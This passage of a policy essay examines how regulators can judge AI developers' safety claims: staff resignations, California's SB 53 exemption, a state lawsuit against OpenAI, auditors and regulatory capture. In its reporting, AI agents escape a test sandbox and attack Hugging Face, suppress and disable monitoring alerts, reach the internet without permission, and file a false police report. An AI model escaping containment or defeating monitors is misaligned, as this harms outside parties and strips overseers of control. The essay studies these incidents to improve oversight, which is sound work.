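The calculation above ignored everyone who stayed. Suppose 500 people work on safety or close to it, and each has a 0.2% chance of resigning publicly over safety in a given year if the developer's practice matches what it publishes, or 0.4% if it falls short. The regulator should then expect about one such resignation a year if practice matches and two if it falls short. If people decide independently, a year with exactly one resignation should lower the regulator's estimate of the probability of a shortfall from 30% to 24%, while a year with three should raise it to 56%. In a large enough workforce,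 a single publicized resignation can therefore be mild evidence that the developer is doing what it says.

Disagreement about AI in general explains some departures better than any fault in a particular company. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. More than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking for ways to slow automated AI development, and most of them presumably kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. He was warning about AI, not accusing Anthropic of misdescribing its work, and he said the company was trying its best.

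What departing staff do next can help a regulator tell whether their complaint is about one firm or all the developers. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so he was evidently still willing to help build powerful AI. That makes it more likely that his complaint was about OpenAI in particular, although he had also gone to work for its competitor. Coxon left the industry altogether, which is consistent with a complaint about all the developers.

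A desire for publicity could also explain the timing and tone of a resignation. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, which paddo takes as a sign that Coxon had briefed the paper under embargo. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Leike's had reached about six million. A regulator should ignore the size of the audience, since Leike had led a safety team and made the more specific complaint. But planning a press campaign doesn't make a claim false, and publicity cannot explain why people still employed at Anthropic risked agreeing with Coxon under their own names.

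Contracts and equity distort the evidence in the other direction, by keeping people quiet. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's practice falls short, and that the chance of a public resignation in a given year is 40% if it does and 20% if it does not. A year without one lowers the regulator's estimate from 30% to 24%. If exit agreements or valuable equity keep three-quarters of these resignations from becoming public, the chances fall to 10% and 5%, and a quiet year lowers the estimate only to 29%. The regulator then learns almost nothing from silence, but a public resignation is as strong evidence as before, because it is still twice as likely where practice falls short.

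Criticism from departing staff may mean more if speaking out was expensive for them. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as self-serving. Coxon reportedly left Anthropic before any of his equity had vested, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. He gave up a potentially large sum, although colleagues who had been there for years had more to lose. OpenAI removed one restraint in 2024 when it released former staff from non-disparagement agreements, but equity can still make people reluctant to damage a company they partly own.

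### What would tell a regulator more

A regulator would learn more from departure rates than from a list of well-known people who left. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of advanced AI at OpenAI had left within months. At the rate SignalFire estimated for OpenAI's recruits, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year, so the safety group's losses look unusually heavy. The comparison is rough, because Kokotajlo was a critic who decided whom to count, and recruits may leave at a different rate from established staff.

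A regulator could ask developers for figures that separate resignations from dismissals and compare safety staff with researchers of similar seniority on other teams. If safety staff left no faster than the others, the mobile job market would be enough to explain the departures. If they left much faster, the cause might still be general pessimism about AI, since people who choose to work on safety are probably more worried to begin with. That pessimism should lead safety staff to leave every developer, so a higher departure rate at one developer than at its rivals would suggest that the company is badly run.

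The regulator also needs to know why people left. It could interview leavers and some of the colleagues who stayed, in confidence, and ask which published commitment the company had failed to keep, when, and who knew. Exit agreements and records of internal warnings would show whether the company had tried to keep the answers quiet. Legislators can ask similar questions in public. The Speaker of New York City Council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). For the three dismissed researchers, an investigator could start with OpenAI's written policies at the time and any surviving messages from the researchers to METR and Redwood.

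## What protects AI developers and regulators when trust is low

A developer that expects regulators to judge it by hindsight has reason to make few promises and admit few mistakes, and regulators who expect this will want to see everything for themselves. The law can protect both sides even when they do not trust each other, by excusing a developer's honest mistakes and giving regulators evidence other than the developer's own reports.

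### Honest mistakes under the AI laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars AI developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The bill exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

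A developer has to meet both conditions. Suppose it writes that its new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and someone later shows that the model can. The exemption protects the developer if it sincerely believed the claim and had run competent tests, but not if it had hardly tested the model.

The exemption covers only statements. A developer that breaks its own framework, or misses the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident, cannot use it, even if the mistake was honest. It can only hope for a lower penalty, since the amount, up to $1 million, depends on the severity of the violation. The defence that Black and colleagues wanted for financial firms would have covered a firm's actions as well as its statements.

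The wording also allows developers to be judged in hindsight. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* refers to taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". After a disaster, a developer accused of misleading people would have to argue about what was foreseeable in front of people who know what happened.

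California's legislators added the exemption by amendment. According to the California State Assembly, they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. New York's law has the same exemption, which the law firm Davis Polk describes as allowing statements about a framework that are "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances".

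SB 53 makes honest incident reporting easier in a few other ways. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, so it does not have to wait until it is sure of every detail. If California designates a federal reporting standard as equivalent or stricter, a developer can follow that standard instead, which gives it a safe harbour of the kind financial firms have. Incident reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, though the attorney general, who alone can seek penalties under SB 53, may see them.

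The European Union protects developers from fines for more kinds of mistake. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model only for breaking the rules "intentionally or negligently", and it must take account of commitments the developer made in the Code of Practice. An error that a careful developer could have made, whether in a statement or a safeguard, should therefore not lead to a fine. The Commission also promised that, until August 2026, if a developer had signed the Code but not yet carried out all of it, it would treat the developer as acting in good faith. That grace period is over. The fines are also much larger than California's, reaching up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

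### California's case against OpenAI

SB 53's exemption does not stop California from suing a developer under older and broader laws. The act states that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California courts can find a business practice fraudulent if it was likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to. A developer could therefore satisfy SB 53's exemption and still lose under the older law, much as the lender in *Plevin* lost despite obeying the regulator's rules.

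It is debatable whether SB 53 could have applied to the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The statute's exclusion is narrower than that. It covers a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and KQED itself notes that nobody had told the models to leave the sandbox. Even so, a state official said that the attack fell short of the reporting threshold.

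The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that its monitoring was robust and its test environments were secure, and that it broke its internal policies. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

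OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major developer had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

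#### Was the attack foreseeable?

To avoid hindsight bias, a court should look for evidence from before 10 July, and there is a fair amount. The complaint points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and had deliberately removed safeguards for its tests. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. KQED reports that in April a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system. The model escaped, then found a way to the wider internet on its own.

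That evidence makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have imagined an escape. It is weaker evidence of how likely an escape was. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's software, and a court would need to know what better isolation or live monitoring would have cost and how much it would have reduced the danger. "Entirely" is probably too strong, but the state doesn't need it, because a risk can be foreseeable enough to demand precautions even if the harm is unlikely.

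OpenAI's point about other developers helps it only a little. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, a company's two tugboats lacked working radios, which would have let the crews hear a storm warning. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to take an obvious precaution. Others are also trying to hold OpenAI's competitors to the same standard. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, as well as OpenAI. Its examples include an agent that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs under this law must normally show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for campaign groups.

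#### An unpredictable penalty

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It also wants the court to order changes to the alleged practices and make the defendants give up any profits from them. The suit names two OpenAI entities, so if the court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But California courts can count misleading communications instead. In 2022 an appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The total was so high because the company had sent out so many brochures and other messages. A developer that cannot tell how a court will count violations has a reason to choose the most cautious wording its lawyers can think of, as Schwarcz's argument about unpredictable liability would suggest.

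### When liability makes developers say less

Bonta presents the case as ordinary accountability. "Whether it's a car or a toy," he said, companies should not build or test things that can hurt people without safeguards (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That seems right for the claim about false assurances, because OpenAI chose those words and could have checked whether they were true. It also seems right for any refusal to answer a subpoena, since investigators can't judge a company fairly if it withholds evidence.

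Bonta's use of OpenAI's voluntary disclosures is more worrying. According to Boone, Bonta also cited an early October report in which OpenAI said its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research paper in which it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other developers will have noticed this, and also that the state counted OpenAI's silence about other incidents against it, so keeping quiet is not safe either. The safest course for a selfish developer is to avoid finding out about incidents, because it can neither disclose nor conceal one it never detected. A regulator that wants candour therefore has to penalise developers for failing to look, and go easier on those that look hard and publish what they find.

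Readers of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a guide to the law, debated a similar effect. One concern was that penalties for false statements would discourage developers from discussing catastrophic risk at all. The reply was that developers already have reasons to avoid the subject, and that penalties for false statements made in bad faith do more good than harm if the law also requires enough detail. SB 53 only partly meets that condition, because it requires frameworks and summaries of risk assessments but not a public list of the times a developer lost control of its models.

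A simple example shows what a good-faith exemption can do. Suppose a developer wants to announce that its staff watch every hacking test live, and the announcement is worth 1 million to it in customers' confidence. It has checked carefully, but there is a 10% chance that staff missed a test somewhere. If a court would penalise any false claim by 30 million, the expected penalty is 3 million, so the developer will publish something vaguer. Now let the law exempt reasonable claims made in good faith, and let q be the chance that the court wrongly refuses the exemption. The expected penalty is

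0.1 × q × 30 million = 3q million.

The developer will make the precise announcement as long as q is below one-third. A careless developer that never checked might have a 60% chance of being wrong and no claim to the exemption, so its expected penalty is 18 million and it will keep quiet. The exemption therefore encourages the careful developer to speak, but only if courts can usually tell it from a careless one after something has gone wrong.

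#### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed on 30 September that it was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers. Several AI developers had signed the Joint Commitment at the White House the day before. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the inquiry began in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC has not said whether it is looking for deception, unfairness or both.

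Deception is the more natural charge for a safety promise. The FTC asks whether a statement or omission matters to consumers and would probably mislead a reasonable one. Its policy also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. This is one of the better protections against hindsight in American law, because the company is judged on the evidence it had when it wrote "isolated" or "monitored", not on what happened later. A developer that keeps its test records can show what evidence it had. Many safety statements may also fall outside the rule, because a phrase like "we take safety seriously" makes no testable claim.

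To prove unfairness, the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Speculation about future AI disasters does not meet that test. OpenAI admitted in September that its agents had sent data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded, and that incident would be a stronger basis for an unfairness claim.

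According to Brinsa, the FTC also plans to ask METR for information. The request is sensible because METR saw transcripts that nobody else outside OpenAI has seen. But it also means that anything a developer tells METR frankly may reach a federal enforcer, so a developer may set narrower terms for the next investigation.

Aviation regulators dealt with a similar problem in the 1970s by letting American pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration does not use a report against the pilot unless it involves a crime or an accident. It also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though investigators may still prove the violation from other evidence. An AI law could protect reports to evaluators in the same way, without protecting a developer from liability for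 the harm itself.

### Whether officials act predictably

A developer can't get much assurance from any one official, because so many have power over it. After the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) led a group of states that wrote to OpenAI. At least eight states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT's users when California filed its suit, and a promise of restraint from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would not bind the other states.

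Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave developers another reason to doubt that officials are predictable. The company agreed a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on American systems.

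Anthropic sued in two courts. In a preliminary ruling in March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures and called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

The Pentagon could have ended the contract, as any customer may when it dislikes a product's restrictions, and other developers would have learned little from that. Instead, officials used a power designed for a different purpose against a company that had openly stated its limits. Judge Lin's order shows that courts can sometimes act within a month, but after the Washington ruling a developer can't count on it. Because the Pentagon was acting as a customer, the dispute is weaker evidence about how a safety regulator would treat a developer that had made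 a reasonable mistake.

State law offers little protection from federal pressure of this kind. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. If a Pentagon contract ruled out a safeguard, the developer could not cite California law as a reason to keep it.

The government's treatment of new models has also troubled people outside Anthropic. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, argued in July that emergency restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models showed the need for predictable procedures and expert review. His complaint is more persuasive because his company competed with Anthropic and might have gained from the restrictions.

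### Evidence that the developer did not write

Regulators, in turn, worry that they must rely on what developers choose to tell them. So far, SB 53 addresses this mainly by protecting employees who speak up. A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

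These protections have large gaps. The new provision does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so it may not have helped Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI dismissed him over his communications with METR. California's legislators removed contractors from the protections. New York's final law omits whistleblower protections and the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

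#### Annual audits and resident evaluators

Illinois has gone further than either state on audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An audit gives regulators an opinion from someone who has seen inside the company. But the audits don't start until 2028, and they will mostly examine decisions the developer has already made. Serious incidents can also happen between yearly audits, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so within about three days.

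Evaluators who work inside a company could notice a problem sooner. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside teams "employee-like access" so that they could check whether a developer keeps its commitments. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) also reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require embedded evaluators.

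In November, Amodei set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It combines evaluators inside companies with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait matters because a flaw found after the model has helped build its successor may be found too late. Without the government's power to block training, an evaluator could only object and hope the company listened.

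Regulators can have staff inside a bank and still miss serious problems. In 2012 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners assigned to JPMorgan Chase when traders in the bank's London office lost $6.2 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left important information about the traders' portfolio out of its reports, and that the examiners had failed to pursue warning signs in what they did receive. An evaluator at an AI company would therefore need to personally choose which transcripts and messages to read, and would need enough computing power and technical skill to make sense of them.

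#### A standards body for AI

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body funded by the industry and led by the United States, partly modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The new body would test models before release for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Testing could be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling a model in the United States. Faegre Drinker notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a similar plan, under which the new body, like FINRA, would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

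The industry could pay specialists far more than a government agency can, which would ease the shortage of expertise that has hampered regulators since before the financial crisis. FINRA can also fine and expel brokers, so a body with its powers would have leverage. But FINRA has had serious failures. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that between 2003 and 2005 its staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources that the financier Allen Stanford's certificates of deposit might be a fraud. The $7 billion fraud did not collapse until 2009.

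This kind of body would also face more difficulties in AI. FINRA collects fees from more than 3,000 firms, so it can lose any one of them without much effect on its budget. A body funded by five or six frontier developers could lose much of its budget if one withdrew, at least while membership was voluntary. Its tests would also cover less than they seem to, because a model that passes a test before release may already have done harm during training, as OpenAI's agents did.

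Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators alone cannot change companies' behaviour. Someone has to set measurement standards, pass failed results to the people who need them and require the company to fix the problem. Otherwise, evaluation may become "a checkbox exercise".

### Does checking replace trust?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC lectures, that no system of guarantees can remove the need for trust. If people doubt a company, they can ask an auditor to vouch for it, and if they doubt the auditor, they can ask someone to inspect the auditor. Adding more checks doesn't help unless the last person checking is someone they have good reason to trust. She also thought that crude targets and constant demands for records can damage the professional judgment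 they are supposed to make accountable. She wanted "intelligent accountability" instead, in which knowledgeable and independent people with enough time judge how well an institution has done its work.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditors rarely have time to inspect an organisation's work itself, so they check whether it has a system for controlling that work. Organisations then build systems that are easy to audit. An auditor of a frontier developer might confirm that a committee approved each risk assessment and that staff completed every form, without finding out whether anyone was monitoring its AI agents.

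Both are right that checking usually means trusting the checker instead. Outsiders don't have to trust anyone when they can rerun a test the developer has published, or compare the old and new versions of a safety framework. But much of what matters inside an AI company is confidential or requires judgment, so the public has to take the checker's word for it.

Moving trust from a developer to an auditor can still be worthwhile, because the auditor may be easier to judge. A regulator could send two auditors to the same company and see whether they agree, as researchers did with nursing home inspectors in Australia. Or it could repeat a sample of the auditor's work. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect financial auditors. In 2023 its inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough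 evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the figure overstates how common the problem is across all audits. No equivalent body inspects AI auditors yet.

#### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were often higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced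 their pollution.

Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether an AI model is safe, so random assignment and repeat measurements might work less well for frontier developers. There are also very few competent AI evaluators to assign. But the experiment still gives a strong reason to worry about the Joint Commitment, under which each developer will hire its own auditor. Enron also chose its own auditor, Arthur Andersen, and in 2000 paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services.

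METR avoids one of these problems, since it took no payment for investigating OpenAI, but its critics object to other ties. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that sceptics in the industry point to many financial and personal connections between METR and Anthropic, which had suggested METR as a possible outside evaluator. Many safety organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, accept free use of their models and take money from funders concerned with existential risk. Some of these ties are hard to avoid, because few people can evaluate a frontier model without having worked on one, and an evaluator that pays for its own access may not be able to afford enough.

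These ties should affect the weight a regulator gives to praise more than the weight it gives to criticism. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a developer's safeguards are sound. An independent evaluator passes 95% of sound developers and 30% of unsound ones, while a friendly one passes 99% and 80%. The table shows the probability that the safeguards are sound after each result.

| Evaluator | After a pass | After a fail |
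|---|---|---|
| Independent | 88% | 14% |
| Friendly | 74% | 10% |

A regulator learns little from a pass by an evaluator that is friendly to the developer, but a fail from that evaluator is stronger evidence of a problem than a fail from an independent one. So METR's ties to Anthropic, if anything, strengthen its finding that one of Anthropic's risk reports failed to support its conclusion. The ties are a bigger problem when METR assesses Anthropic's competitors, who may fear that it will be harsher on them. A regulator could address much of this by keeping a list of qualified evaluators, assigning them to developers itself, and paying them from a fee on all developers.

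### The regulatory capture objection

Some opponents think outside oversight would benefit the companies it is supposed to restrain. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of its regulation and uses it to keep competitors out. Olson reports that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley had already argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. Another investor, Gavin Baker, accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

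The concern that oversight would favor the leading developers has some merit. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have the money to satisfy almost any test, and a standards body funded by the leading developers could write tests that suit their own methods. Companies that publish their models' weights are especially vulnerable to badly designed rules. Anthropic could manage a rule that made developers responsible for everything users did with a model, because it can watch how customers use its models, but the same rule would be close to a ban for a company that lets anyone download its models. Businesses that use cheap Chinese models would also lose if oversight became a reason to restrict those models.

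A rule can benefit a company and still be a good rule, so objections on that ground have to be about particular terms. The laws passed so far put most of their burden on the leading developers. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to large developers, and its stated aims include "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would set back the developer with the strongest model the most and give its competitors time to catch up. A government power to block training is more dangerous, because officials could use it against a newcomer that established companies had called reckless.

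The objection about capture also applies to the current system. When no outsider can check a developer's tests, the developer decides for itself whether it has passed, and the industry already controls its own regulation. The risk of capture under a new body therefore depends on who would write the tests, who would appoint and pay the evaluators, and whether a small company could challenge a decision that kept its model off the market. Hassabis's plan is weak on funding because the industry would pay for the body. Bessent's version would reportedly require the body to answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission. This is a partial remedy, but its value depends on how willing the commission is to overrule the companies that know most about the technology.
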